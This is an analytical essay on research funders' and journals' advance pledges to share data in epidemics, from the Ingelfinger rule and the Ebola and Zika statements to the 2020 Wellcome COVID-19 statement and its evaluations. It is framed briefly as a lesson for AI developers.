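# Advance data-sharing pledges by research funders and journals in COVID-19, and what they suggest for AI developers in a crisis

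## Why outbreak results were withheld, and the agreements of 2015 to 2018

Research funders and scientific journals have several times promised to share findings faster than usual in an epidemic. On 31 January 2020, the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation that funds health research, published one such promise about the new coronavirus. It renewed a promise that Wellcome had coordinated in February 2016, during the Zika epidemic. A promise made before an emergency about what the signers will do when it arrives is an advance commitment. How well the funders and journals kept theirs bears on whether AI developers would share more in a crisis if they had committed themselves beforehand, and on what the commitment would have to contain. When an AI system causes harm or does something nobody authorised, the company that trained it holds most of the evidence and may have commercial and legal reasons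 to release little of it.

### Credit and the Ingelfinger rule

Academic scientists get jobs, promotions and recognition largely through papers in peer-reviewed journals, and credit for a finding goes to whoever publishes it first. If a researcher releases results before the paper appears, a rival may use the data to publish first, or a journal may reject the paper because its content is no longer new.

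The refusals go back to 1969, when Franz Ingelfinger, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), announced that the journal would not publish work that had already appeared elsewhere or gone to the press. According to Resnik's *Electronic Preprints and the Ingelfinger Rule*, the policy was meant to keep the journal's articles original and to deter scientists from publicizing results without peer review. By 1996, many other medical journals had adopted the policy, known as the Ingelfinger rule (Altman, *The Ingelfinger rule, embargoes, and journal peer review*). Critics said the rule slowed the flow of information, and defenders replied that results released before peer review might be wrong.

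The rule had exceptions, including conference posters and abstracts, but Resnik recounts that in 1995 NEJM's editors decided that an author who posted an article on a preprint server could no longer publish it in the journal. (A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review.) An older version of the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), reproduced in ICMJE's *Notes for Authors*, allowed early release of data from an accepted paper in a few cases, such as a public health emergency, but even then "only by arrangement with the editor".

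Journals were slow in any case. According to a study of epidemiological papers on the 2003 SARS epidemic, cited in *Journals, Academics, and Pandemics* (2010), researchers had submitted only 22% of the papers before the epidemic ended, and journals had accepted 8%.

It is hard to say how much damage the Ingelfinger rule itself did. Trish Groves, head of research at *The BMJ*, thought that researchers in the Ebola epidemic had held back data because of a "mostly unfounded fear" of rejection. But in *How research data sharing can save lives*, Groves (2015) also asked whether people had died because of the rule. Even if the fear was unfounded, it could do as much harm as a real ban. She added that the people collecting vital information in the field were too busy to write the papers they were saving it for.

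Results were also withheld for reasons other than publication. GloPID-R, a network of outbreak research funders, based its case study *Data Sharing during the West Africa Ebola Public Health Emergency* (2018) on 26 interviews. Patient confidentiality was the barrier people cited most consistently. Two interviewees thought that drug companies kept quiet about failed Ebola treatments because the same compounds were candidates against other diseases, and bad news might have frightened investors or regulators.

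### Missing Ebola genomes, 2014

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people between December 2013 and April 2016. In April 2014 an international group sequenced three virus genomes from patients in Guinea and released them the same month. In June a team at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts sequenced 99 more, from patients in Sierra Leone, and immediately uploaded them to GenBank, a public repository where researchers deposit data. Yozwiak, Schaffner and Sabeti, members of that team, wrote in *Nature* in February 2015 that the release had led drug and vaccine developers to contact them unprompted. They also reported that the sequences had confirmed that the virus had crossed from Guinea into Sierra Leone and that people were passing it to one another, rather than catching it repeatedly from bats or other animals.

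Then, for three months, nobody made a new sequence public. Meanwhile the epidemic grew to more than 13,000 cases and 5,000 deaths, according to Vogel's *Delays hinder Ebola genomics* (*Science*, 7 November 2014). Scientists could not tell whether the virus was changing in ways that would defeat diagnostic tests or future vaccines, and they could not use its family tree to trace hotspots of transmission. No sequences from Liberia were public, although the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had some. It had announced in August that it had sequenced the virus from patients treated in the United States, whose infections came from Liberia, but by November it had not placed the data in any public repository. Andrew Rambaut, an evolutionary biologist at Edinburgh, told Vogel that even one of those genomes would have been useful. A CDC scientist replied that the agency had shared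 the sequences with the public health community and was working on a public submission.

Secrecy does not explain the whole gap. Vogel reported that overwhelmed health ministries were slow to approve exports of blood samples, and that a laboratory in Hamburg had close to 3,000 samples from Guinea which it had not sequenced because its staff were in the field. Much of the missing data did not exist yet, and no promise from a journal would have produced it. The CDC did not cite publication as its reason for waiting. The episode shows only that some groups held sequences that others needed, and that no rule or agreement required their release.

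ZMapp, an experimental drug that a handful of patients received before supplies ran out in August 2014, is a better example of a case in which publication was the stated reason for withholding results. According to GloPID-R, the researchers did not release details of how those patients had reacted because they feared they could then no longer publish on the cases. Trial results were also slow to appear. By November 2017 the US registry of clinical trials listed 35 completed Ebola trials, of which 30 had passed the World Health Organization's one-year deadline for disclosure, and none had a summary of its results in the registry. Researchers took a median of 297 days after a study ended to submit it to the journal that eventually published it, and publication took a median of 178 more days, so faster peer review could have removed only part of the delay. Researchers also made little use of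 preprints, posting only 16 Ebola results before 2016 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology.

### The Geneva consultation and the editors' assurance

On 1 and 2 September 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought scientists, journal editors, companies, funders and officials from more than 20 countries to Geneva to decide what people should share in the next emergency. *Developing Global Norms for Sharing Data and Results during Public Health Emergencies* (Modjarrad, Moorthy and colleagues, 2016) is the fullest account of the meeting. The participants agreed that sharing before publication should become the norm in an emergency, that researchers remained responsible for the quality of what they released, and that anyone who held data back should have to explain why. They also wanted funders' grant agreements to require rapid sharing of interim trial results.

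Four editors attended, from *The BMJ*, the Nature journals, NEJM and the PLOS journals. They assured the meeting that early disclosure "must not and will not prejudice journal publication", in the words of the WHO summary, which Groves, one of the four, reproduced. In November the ICMJE followed by amending its recommendations, which a great many medical journals apply. *Can Data Sharing Become the Path of Least Resistance?* (2016), an editorial by the editors of *PLOS Medicine*, reports that authors could now release information with immediate implications for public health without asking an editor first or worrying that a journal would refuse the later paper. The ICMJE also let public health officials define an emergency, so the assurance could apply to a local outbreak.

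The Geneva meeting did less to resolve the worry about rivals. Participants acknowledged that people who generate data fear that others will analyse and publish it without giving them credit. They proposed training analysts in poorer countries and drafting template data-use agreements that would settle credit in advance. The policy statement that followed, WHO (2016), recorded a consensus that countries should share epidemiological data by default, but with a right to opt out, since the data belongs to the country where it arises.

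Some of the funders wanted journals to go further and require early sharing. *Providing incentives to share data early in health emergencies* (Whitty, Mundel and colleagues, 2015) proposed that journals publish research from an emergency only if the researchers stated that they had shared their data and results with the responders at the earliest opportunity. The paper's authors included the director of Wellcome and England's chief medical officer. Their proposal had a precedent in the ICMJE journals' earlier refusal to publish clinical trials that nobody had registered in advance, after which registration became normal practice. The ICMJE editors did not adopt such a condition for data sharing. Their current recommendations, in *Overlapping Publications*, encourage editors to give priority to authors who have made crucial data public without delay, but each editor may decide whether to do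 so.

### The 2016 statement

In February 2016 WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its highest formal alert at the time, over a cluster of birth defects and neurological disorders in Brazil linked to the Zika virus. Jeremy Farrar, the director of Wellcome, then sent funders and journals a draft joint statement. He asked for answers by 15:00 GMT the next day, a Wednesday, and proposed to publish by 22:00 that evening. Wellcome issued the statement that Wednesday, 10 February. A notice in eLife (2016) gives the same date and lists 30 signatories. Wellcome's *Global scientific community commits to sharing data on Zika* lists 33, and its later *Statement on data sharing in public health emergencies* lists 57. Signatories included the US National Institutes of Health, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Médecins Sans Frontières, NEJM, *The Lancet*, Springer Nature and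 eventually the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

The operative part is two sentences of promises from the journals and one from the funders:

- The journals would make all their content on the Zika virus free to access. They would also not refuse a paper because its authors had already deposited the data or a preprint for unrestricted use.
- The funders would require researchers whose work was relevant to public health emergencies to set up ways of sharing quality-assured interim and final data "as rapidly and widely as possible", including with WHO.

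These promises match Farrar's draft word for word. Between draft and publication the signers changed only the framing, mainly so that organisations other than journals and funders could join. An organisation can endorse a principle in a day, but that is hardly enough time to rewrite grant conditions or work out who will check compliance. The text has no deadline for the funders, no monitoring procedure and no penalty.

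The journals' commitment was also narrow. Wellcome presented the statement as a commitment for Zika and future emergencies, but the journals offered free access only to papers on Zika, so a new disease would need a new promise. "Free to access" means that anyone can read the article for free, but the publisher grants no licence for reuse and can close the article again. An open access article carries a licence that permits reuse and that the publisher cannot withdraw. The journals also did not undertake to publish the underlying data, or even to ask authors for a data availability statement, which says whether and where readers can obtain a paper's data.

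One signatory, WHO's *Bulletin*, went considerably further. It undertook to post every Zika manuscript online within 24 hours of submission, while it was still under review, with an open licence and a permanent identifier that secured the authors' claim to have been first. *Data sharing in public health emergencies* (Dye, Bartolomeos and colleagues, 2016), which announced the scheme, added that WHO would publish as a working paper any manuscript that no suitable journal accepted.

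### What the promise changed for an author

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the journals' assurance could help. Suppose a paper is worth 100 to its author if she publishes it first and in the journal she wants, and nothing otherwise. If she withholds her data until publication, she gets the 100. (In reality a rival might still publish first, so withholding is a little less attractive than it looks here.) If she deposits the data at once, she expects a 20% chance that the journal refuses the paper as already public and a 30% chance that another group uses her data to publish first. If these risks are independent, the paper's expected value to her is 100 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 56, which is 44 less than if she withholds the data.

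Once the journals promise not to refuse, the 20% falls to zero and the value rises to 100 × 0.7 = 70. She still loses 30 by sharing, and nothing offsets that loss because the 2016 statement includes no reward for sharing a dataset.

A preprint puts a researcher's name and a date on her finding and need not include the raw data, so the chance that a rival takes the credit is smaller, say 5%.

| What the author does | Chance of refusal | Chance a rival is first | Expected value (invented) |
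|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds until publication | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Deposits data, before the journals' promise | 20% | 30% | 56 |
| Deposits data, after it | 0 | 30% | 70 |
| Posts a preprint, before the promise | 20% | 5% | 76 |
| Posts a preprint, after it | 0 | 5% | 95 |

On these figures, the promise removes nearly all of an author's loss from posting a preprint but leaves most of the loss from releasing data. An author who thinks only of her career would still withhold in every row. But most scientists want to help in an epidemic. One who values helping at 35 would withhold her data without the promise, when the loss from sharing is 44, and deposit it with the promise, when the loss is 30. The assurance affects people near the margin by changing what they believe. If the true chance of refusal was always close to zero, as Groves suspected, the journals gave up very little and could still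 change behaviour by saying clearly that sharing would not lead to refusal.

*Promotion of data sharing needs more than an emergency*, an analysis of clinical trial registrations, suggests that a declared emergency also gives those who hold data on the disease more to lose, because it makes the data more valuable academically. If the paper is worth 300 instead of 100, the expected loss from the same 30% risk rises from 30 to 90.

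In 1996, genome scientists found one way to reach the remaining 30. The heads of the main laboratories in the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda and agreed to release longer stretches of DNA sequence within 24 hours of producing them. In exchange, the laboratories kept the right to publish first on their own complete data. Yozwiak and colleagues wanted a similar arrangement for outbreaks, in which other users of the data would respect the producers' announced plans for perhaps six months. They conceded that it would be harder to sustain, because the genome laboratories were a stable group who knew one another, while each outbreak brings in new people.

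A funder can also get the author to share by requiring it, provided the funder enforces the requirement. Suppose she would lose a future grant worth 200 to her if she were caught breaking the rule. She would then share if she thought the chance of being caught was above 15%, since 15% of 200 is 30. If no one checks, the requirement gives her no further reason to share, however firmly it is worded.

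### The 2018 Ebola statement and the funders' principles

By late 2018 few funders required rapid data sharing in emergencies. Norton (2019), in *Data sharing in Public Health Emergencies to maximise health benefits*, surveyed 15 members of GloPID-R. Twelve had, or nearly had, a general data-sharing policy, but only six said they had a policy or grant condition on rapid sharing in emergencies, and only four could supply examples of the wording. Four of the funders without an emergency policy or condition had promised to "require" sharing when they signed the 2016 statement: the UK Medical Research Council, the Gates Foundation, the Institut Pasteur and Japan's Agency for Medical Research and Development. Some funders told Norton that the subject was too specific for an institution-wide policy and that they would rather put it into individual grants, but that approach leaves out research already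 funded when an outbreak begins. The European Commission had closed this gap with a standing grant condition that required researchers to open their data within a month if their work turned out to be relevant to an emergency, subject to safeguards for patients.

Norton's survey also showed a problem with the trigger, the event that brings an advance commitment into force. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo in the spring of 2018, Wellcome organised another statement, which GloPID-R's *Supporting Data Sharing Relevant to the Ebola Outbreak* (2018) reproduces. The statement repeats the 2016 promises almost unchanged, calls on the earlier signatories and others to adopt the same approach, and encourages researchers to use preprints. But WHO had not declared an international emergency, and one funder that had signed in 2016 told Norton that it could not sign this time because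 it could not enforce its own rule on rapid sharing without a declaration.

The 2018 list has only 14 organisations. It includes *The Lancet*'s publishing group, PLOS and the Gates Foundation, but omits NEJM, the JAMA Network, Springer Nature and the US National Institutes of Health, all of which signed in 2016. The list may be incomplete, since it also omits the European Commission, which the accompanying announcement counts as a signatory. Most of the absences have no public explanation. Still, the funder's difficulty reflected a real defect in the design. Early sharing is most useful while an outbreak is small enough to stop, which is also when WHO is least likely to have declared an emergency. Norton recommended that the funders agree on their own trigger, perhaps starting with research on any pathogen that can cause epidemics, and that they all adopt the Commission's one-month limit.

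GloPID-R, meanwhile, tried to turn the 2016 promise into a working system. It set up a data-sharing group in March 2016, a month after the statement, and drew up seven principles: sharing should be timely, ethical, accessible, transparent, equitable and fair, and the data should be of good quality. The principles were a non-binding framework for discussion. *Progress in promoting data sharing in public health emergencies* (Littler, Boon and colleagues, 2017) presented them for comment and listed what was still missing, including shared repositories and a clear way to credit the people who supply data. GloPID-R's *Roadmap for Data Sharing in Public Health Emergencies* (2019), published seven months before Wellcome's coronavirus statement, still counted academic publishing and the career incentives attached to it among the obstacles to timely sharing.

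## The January 2020 statement and how it was evaluated

On 29 January 2020 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a study of 425 people infected with the new coronavirus. The study concluded that the virus had been spreading between close contacts since the middle of December, but the Chinese authorities had confirmed human-to-human transmission only on 20 January. Senior scientists at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (Chinese CDC) had helped write the paper, and many readers in China decided that the agency had known about this transmission for weeks. Caixin's *New Paper Raises Fresh Doubts Over Authorities’ Withholding of Coronavirus Details* (2020) quotes Wang Liming, a neuroscientist at Zhejiang University, who called the paper the first "unmistakable evidence" of deliberate concealment. On the day the paper came out, the science ministry urged researchers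 to concentrate on fighting the epidemic rather than publishing.

The Chinese CDC replied on 31 January that the study was retrospective. Feng Zijian, a deputy director, told Caixin that the centre had obtained the data on the 425 cases only on 23 January and had submitted its contributions to the paper on 25 and 26 January. Gao Fu, the director, said they had published to inform experts around the world and get their help. If Feng's dates are right, the paper came out six days after the centre obtained the data, so the wish to publish cannot have delayed a warning by more than six days.

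The reply does not settle what officials knew earlier in the month. Seven medical workers in the study caught the virus between 1 and 11 January, while Wuhan's health commission was still announcing that it had found no obvious human-to-human transmission. Yang Gonghuan, a former deputy head of the Chinese CDC, asked whether experts had withheld the facts or had reported them to officials who did not act in time. Journals and funders can influence whether scientists withhold results for the sake of a paper, but they can do little when officials ignore a warning.

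Wellcome published the 2020 statement on the same Friday that the Chinese CDC replied. Its list of signatories includes the Chinese CDC and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

### Who could carry out each commitment

Wellcome's *Sharing research data and findings relevant to the novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* contains five commitments. The first was to make all peer-reviewed papers on the outbreak open access immediately, or at least free to read while the outbreak lasted. A publisher can do this alone because it controls the paywall, but it has to find the papers. *From intent to impact* (Chiarelli, Loffreda and colleagues, 2022), the main evaluation of the statement, reports that publishers large and small had to design new procedures to do so, such as tagging COVID-19 work in their manuscript systems. A funder or university could help by paying open access fees, and a university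 could also put its researchers' manuscripts in a repository.

The next promise was to share findings with WHO as soon as authors submitted them to a journal. Under the statement, the journal must do the sharing, with the authors' knowledge. Among the signatories, only journals were in a position to do this, because universities usually know little about what their researchers are submitting, and funders know even less.

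The signatories also promised that findings would appear on preprint servers before journal publication, with a clear statement of whether the underlying data were available. Researchers decide whether to post a preprint, but a journal can encourage them to do so or refuse to review a paper without one, and a funder can make posting a condition of the grant. Chiarelli and colleagues thought that full compliance would ideally have required such a mandate, but their review found none. They seem to have missed eLife. One of its editors explains in *Scholarly Communication in Times of Crisis* (Waltman, Pinfield and colleagues, 2021), the other large evaluation, that since July 2021 the journal has reviewed only research articles posted as preprints. So a journal could impose the condition, although eLife did so almost eighteen months after the statement and for all its subjects, not just COVID-19.

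The commitment on data was the hardest for the signatories to carry out. Under it, researchers would share interim and final data "as rapidly and widely as possible", together with the protocols and standards used to collect it. A journal can require the data behind a paper, but only once the paper is submitted, when the time for sharing interim data has mostly passed. A funder is involved from the start and can make early sharing a condition of the grant. A university can also require early sharing because it employs the researchers, but few universities signed. Chiarelli and colleagues suggest this was because the statement called on researchers, journals and funders but did not mention research institutions.

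Finally, the journals would tell authors that sharing data or a preprint early would not count against a later paper. Only journals could give this assurance, and those that had signed in 2016 had already given it.

Publishers could therefore keep their promises about access, WHO and their own acceptance rules with cooperation only from WHO. The promises about preprints and data depended on researchers, who had not signed the statement.

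### "Work together to help ensure"

All five commitments follow the words "we commit to work together to help ensure". A publisher could break that promise on free access only by doing next to nothing, whereas a single paper behind its paywall would have broken a promise to ensure free access. The wording makes some sense for data and preprints, which no signatory could guarantee, but less for a publisher's own paywall, which it controls.

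The 2016 statement was clearer about who was responsible, with separate promises for journals and funders. The 2020 list drops the funders' promise to require sharing and says instead that "researchers share" their data. The 2020 statement's opening paragraphs affirm the 2016 principles, so a funder that signed both could hardly claim that its earlier promise had lapsed. A funder that signed only the 2020 statement had promised to help with sharing but not to require it.

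The statement sets no targets, such as a share of papers with a preprint or a number of days within which data should be public. The signatories also did not commit to tracking or reporting their progress. When Chiarelli and colleagues asked how they had followed up, most funders said they had not monitored whether they were meeting the commitments. One said it lacked the tools to do so and that data sharing was even harder to monitor. Others reasoned that the researchers they funded would comply if publishers did. That reasoning holds for free access to papers, but a publisher can make all its papers free even if some of its authors never post a preprint or release a dataset.

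Publishers monitored compliance more than funders did, for example by tracking how many of their COVID-19 papers had a preprint or a linked dataset. But Springer Nature acknowledged in Waltman and colleagues that its checks on authors varied across its more than 3,000 journals because it had put its resources into fast review and publication. Neither publishers nor funders had any measures for dealing with non-compliance, so researchers and signatories who ignored the commitments faced no penalty.

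Chiarelli and colleagues think the signatories probably wanted to encourage openness rather than set up formal monitoring. They recommend that the organisers of any future statement publish indicators with it or within weeks. They admit that specific targets may put some organisations off signing, but expect the gain in compliance to outweigh the loss of signatures. They may well be right, but this is a judgement. Nobody has tried a statement of this kind with targets and an audit, so there is nothing to compare the 2020 statement with.

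### How far the promise was made in advance

WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, one day before Wellcome published the statement, so it was not strictly an advance pledge. But Wellcome's staff had written it by updating the texts of 2016 and 2018, and they showed the draft first to organisations that had signed in 2016. Most responded well, and a few suggested changes to the wording. Of all the organisations Wellcome approached, one declined to sign.

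Only two of the five commitments were already in force, the journals' assurance about early sharing and the funders' promise on data. Neither was limited to Zika, so the organisations that signed in 2016 had made those two in advance. The commitments to give free access to coronavirus papers, send submissions to WHO and get findings onto preprint servers were new. At most 57 organisations are listed for 2016, so at least 103 of the 2020 statement's eventual 160 signatories were making such a promise on Wellcome's list for the first time.

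The earlier round helped Wellcome act quickly, because it already had a text that many important journals and funders had accepted, and it knew whom to ask. The people Chiarelli and colleagues interviewed considered the early date a main reason for the statement's influence, because a few months later organisations might have joined another initiative or made their own arrangements. In March 2020 publishers agreed to deposit coronavirus papers in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical articles, and in April a group of publishers and related organisations launched the COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative, partly to work out how to implement the Wellcome statement.

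The signatories also wrote that they "intend to apply the principles" to similar future outbreaks where wide and rapid data sharing would bring a significant public health benefit. This advance commitment has no definite trigger, because they did not say who would decide whether an outbreak was similar enough or the benefit was significant.

### Who signed, and why

More than 50 organisations had signed when the statement came out, according to Research Professional News' *Research organisations commit to data-sharing drive, as respiratory virus continues to spread*. Wellcome invited others to get in touch, and the list grew to 160. Chiarelli and colleagues count 40 publishers and journals, including the five largest academic publishers (Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley), 29 research funders, 14 learned societies and their publishers, 13 universities and other research-performing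 organisations, and 5 preprint servers. The other 59, more than a third, fall into none of these groups. The full list includes drug companies such as Johnson & Johnson and Takeda, government agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, and networks and charities. Many of these run no journal and fund little research, and it is not obvious what they were supposed to do after signing.

All 160 signatories received a survey about their reasons for signing, and 55 replied. Respondents could give several reasons. Of the 55, 87% said the statement was in line with what they were already doing about COVID-19, 57% said signing helped them show that they were in step with similar organisations, and 45% found the statement useful as a focus for discussions about open research. One person the consultants interviewed called the statement "preaching to the choir". Many signatories had begun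 to organise their response before they signed, and in January 2020 Elsevier and Springer Nature both launched web pages that collected coronavirus research.

The organisations that replied to the survey may differ from the 105 that did not. The keenest probably replied, which would exaggerate the share that already supported the statement's aims. But only one organisation refused to sign, and the statement contained no penalty, and both facts support the survey's finding.

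The statement may still have been useful. It may have shown organisations that wanted to share what to do first, and a public commitment may have helped staff who favoured openness get new rules past their colleagues. Chiarelli and colleagues heard from signatories that the statement had helped them align with others and set policy during the pandemic. They suspect that without it each organisation would have concentrated on the kind of openness it cared about most. That is plausible, though it rests on what the signatories said about themselves.

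### The two evaluations

Waltman and colleagues published first, in December 2021, for the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which studies how research is funded, carried out and published. They covered the period to the middle of 2021, combining analyses of publication data with a survey of people who had posted COVID-19 preprints and with case studies, including statements by five publishers on how they had put the commitments into practice. They mainly asked whether COVID-19 research across all publishers had become free to read, available as preprints and accompanied by data. This is a good way to find out whether the outcomes the signatories promised came about. For instance, they could find a preprint for only 5% of peer-reviewed COVID-19 papers, so the preprint commitment had clearly not worked as intended. But they could not tell whether signing had made a difference, because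 they did not separate signatories' papers from the rest.

The consultancy Research Consulting tried to answer that question in the evaluation by Chiarelli and colleagues, published in June 2022. Besides the survey, the team reviewed more than 130 publications and interviewed 16 people who were available and willing to talk. Science-Metrix, a firm that analyses publication data, did the quantitative work. Vignola-Gagné, Campbell and colleagues (2022) describe that work in detail in *Understanding the impact of the COVID-19 open sharing statement*, and knew of no other study that had compared signatories with non-signatories.

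The evaluators collected about 160,000 journal papers and 38,000 preprints on COVID-19 from January 2020 to October 2021. A journal paper counted as a signatory paper if a signatory had published it, funded it or employed one of its authors. The records often did not show who had funded the research, so the evaluators could determine the status of only 37% of the journal papers and 13% of the preprints. They left the rest out of the comparison.

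The excluded papers are unlikely to be a random sample. More than 93,000 had no funding information in Scopus, the publication database the team used. The team checked some of these by hand and found that a little over 20% did have a funder, while more than 40% gave no indication either way. Research that nobody specifically paid for, such as a hospital doctor's report on a few patients, is probably under-represented among the papers that were kept.

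Of the roughly 60,000 journal papers that remained, 84% (about 50,500) were signatory papers. About 36,000 of those counted as signatory papers only because the journal that published them had signed. An average over all signatory papers therefore mainly reflects the journals that signed, and is weaker evidence about the funders, who had more power over preprints and data.

The team's measures of data sharing and preprinting were also incomplete. The team needed a paper's full text to check for a data availability statement, and it had the full text for about half of the signatory papers but only 29% of the others. Its search terms also found only 62% of the statements present. The team counted preprints only on arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv and SSRN. It omitted Research Square, where Springer Nature helped authors post their papers during peer review. Because Springer Nature is one of the largest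 signatories, this omission probably makes the signatories' record on preprints look worse than it was.

The people behind both evaluations had an interest in the result. Wellcome drafted the statement and then commissioned the 2022 evaluation with two signatories, the Gates Foundation and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British public research funder. Science-Metrix's *Assessing the evolution of open science practices* (2022) describes all three as having issued the statement together. The three funders also helped draw up the hypotheses that the consultants tested. Science-Metrix belongs to Elsevier, a signatory that also owns Scopus and SSRN, and 17 of the 21 contributors that Vignola-Gagné and colleagues list worked for Elsevier or one of its companies.

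The RoRI team was no more independent. Eight of its 15 members worked or had recently worked for publishers, seven of them for signatories. Every member was associated with the Rapid Review Initiative, which the report also assessed. Wellcome is a core funder of RoRI, and Waltman and colleagues acknowledge its support for the two lead authors.

These interests do not seem to have kept either team from reporting bad results. Both concluded that preprints and data sharing had fallen well short of what the signatories had promised, and Science-Metrix released its data and most of its code so that others could check the figures. The interests are more relevant to the fact that neither team set out to rate signatories individually. The 2022 evaluation explicitly did not assess any single organisation's compliance, and the five publishers in the RoRI report described their own conduct. The documents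 therefore show how signatories did on average, but not which ones broke their pledges.

### Comparing the change in two groups

COVID-19 papers linked to signatories had preprints more often than other papers did. That alone is little evidence that the statement had an effect, because the organisations that signed may always have been more open. Comparing signatories before and after January 2020 doesn't help much either, since the pandemic made almost everyone more willing to post preprints. Difference-in-differences addresses both problems by comparing the change among signatories with the change among non-signatories.

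As there was no COVID-19 research in 2018 and 2019, Vignola-Gagné and colleagues used papers from those years on other viral respiratory diseases, including SARS and MERS, as the starting point. In their most cautious calculation the share of papers with an earlier preprint changed as follows:

| | Respiratory viruses, 2018–2019 | COVID-19, 2020–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory papers | 2% | 11% | +9 points |
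| Other papers | 1% | 5% | +4 points |

The other papers are used to estimate how much signatory papers would have changed without the statement. If signatory papers would also have gained 4 points, the remaining 9 − 4 = 5 points can be attributed to the statement (4.6 with unrounded figures). To see how much this estimate depended on the particular papers in the sample, the team drew many new samples from the same papers and recalculated it each time; 95% of the results lay between 3.6 and 5.8 points. That range accounts for chance in the choice of papers, but not for the possibility that the two groups would have changed by different amounts even without the statement.

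There is good reason to think that the signatories' lead would have grown even without the statement. Most of the signatories that answered the survey were already acting before they signed, and organisations keen on openness may well respond more strongly to a pandemic than others do. The method accounts for the lead that signatories had in 2018, but not for any growth in that lead that would have happened without the statement. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues say they could not separate the effect of the statement from that of measures signatories took independently, and they urge caution.

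The result also depends on whether one expects the pandemic to add the same number of points to both groups or to multiply both shares by the same factor. Preprints became about five times as common among the other papers. If they had also become five times as common among signatory papers without the statement, the share would have gone from 2% to 10%, leaving only 1 of the 5 points unexplained. This arithmetic is rough, because a rounded 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. But with such low starting values, the choice of assumption changes the result a good deal, and it cannot be tested with these four figures.

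Some errors could instead make the statement's effect look too small. Organisations that never signed may have copied signatories or felt pressure to keep up with them, in which case subtracting the gain in their papers would remove part of the statement's effect. The Rapid Review Initiative also promoted preprints, and several of its members had signed the statement, so some of the signatories' gain may be due to the initiative's work. But its members had come together partly to carry out the statement, so it is unclear whether its contribution should be subtracted.

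The team also tried stricter comparisons. Some used only papers with at least one author who had published in all four groups, so that differences in seniority, gender or field would not distort the result. These gave larger estimates, up to 29 points. In one case, the share of signatory papers with a preprint rose from 5% to 45%, while the share of other papers with one rose from 0% to 12%. The larger estimates are less useful than they look because few researchers had published in all four groups, those who had are hardly typical, and the ranges are very wide. One estimate of 20 points had a range of 0.5 to 40.

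All six versions of the calculation gave a positive result, which is fairly strong evidence that preprints increased more among signatory papers than among others. Vignola-Gagné and colleagues conclude that the statement "likely contributed" to this. A small contribution seems plausible, but the figures are also consistent with most signatories being organisations that would have done more anyway.

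## Free access to paywalled papers

Academic journals make money in two main ways. Subscription journals sell access to university libraries and keep their papers behind a paywall for everyone else. Open access journals usually charge the author or the author's funder a fee, called an article processing charge. Many subscription journals also sell open access for individual papers. Open access journals already met the first promise of the 2020 statement, so mainly subscription journals had to change.

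### Opening the papers, January to March 2020

Waltman and colleagues note that some publishers began making coronavirus papers free to read in January 2020. Elsevier and Springer Nature launched web portals for coronavirus research that month, and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Wiley, Oxford University Press and others also built them. On 30 January, the day before Wellcome published the statement, the publishers' trade association, STM, contacted its members to widen the effort. By STM's own account in *Coronavirus (Covid-2019)*, publishers opened more than 32,000 articles, chapters and other items over the following days and weeks. Nearly 100 organisations had signed Wellcome's statement by 13 February, according to Yasinski's *Journals Open Access to Coronavirus Resources*.

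Readers were pressing for the same thing. A group called Free Read ran a petition to unlock 32,544 articles and declared victory on 6 March. *Humanity wins* (2020), the group's closing message, thanked publishers for listening and credited three people who had warned about the harm of paywalled science during the Ebola epidemic. It is hard to say how much the petition achieved, since STM's members were opening papers at the same time. But it does show that outsiders could monitor the publishers' promise, because anyone who met a paywall on a coronavirus paper knew that its publisher had not kept it.

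The portals were scattered across publishers' sites and designed for people reading one paper at a time. On 13 March 2020 the science and technology advisers of a dozen governments, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Italy, Australia and Brazil, asked publishers to go further. According to PubMed Central's *PMC COVID-19 Collection*, they wanted publishers to put their coronavirus papers, with any available data, in PubMed Central and other public repositories. By mid-March more than 30 publishers had promised free access, and more than 50 publishers and societies eventually contributed to the PubMed Central collection.

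The US National Library of Medicine (NLM), which runs PubMed Central, relaxed its rules to get the papers quickly. It accepted individual articles through special channels, took PDFs alone when no other format was ready, and worked with publishers that had no formal agreement with the archive. Publishers chose which articles to deposit (PubMed Central, *PMC COVID-19 Collection FAQ*), and some added older work on SARS and MERS. The collection had passed 100,000 articles by December 2020 (Price, 2020, *The COVID-19 Initiative in PubMed Central Reaches 100K Articles*) and 350,000 by June 2023.

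The deposits came with licences that allowed text mining, in which a program searches a large body of papers for patterns or answers. Early in the pandemic, PubMed was adding an estimated 1,000 papers on COVID-19 a week, more than anyone could read. Text mining requires text in a form that a program can process, and permission to copy it. The Allen Institute for AI worked with several partners on a collection for text mining, the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset (CORD-19). It supplied the full text of a very large number of papers, with details such as titles and authors.

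### Finding the papers and waiving the fees

Publishers tagged coronavirus papers in their manuscript systems because they had to find them before they could make them free to read. Waltman and colleagues, who also had to identify such papers, counted a paper as COVID-19 research if its title or abstract contained one of seven terms, such as "covid-19" or "sars-cov". A search like this will miss an older study of ventilators that a hospital suddenly needs. It may also include papers that mention the pandemic only because it is topical. San Torcuato, Bautista-Puig and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this weakness in their own study, *Tracking Openness and Topic Evolution of COVID-19 Publications January 2020-March 2021*.

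Springer Nature looked systematically for COVID-19 articles that were not already open access and made them free on its journals' websites. It charged authors nothing for this, but it did not add a reuse licence. The policy covered only primary research articles in journals, although the company also gave PubMed Central nearly 3,000 book chapters. By the end of 2021 it had deposited more than 65,000 works there.

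All of Hindawi's more than 200 journals were open access, so it had no paywalls to remove. For the first 12 months of the pandemic, it waived the publishing charge on every COVID-19 research article, which made publishing easier for authors who could not pay. Its staff also identified these submissions early and quickly rejected article types its journals did not publish, so that the authors could submit them elsewhere.

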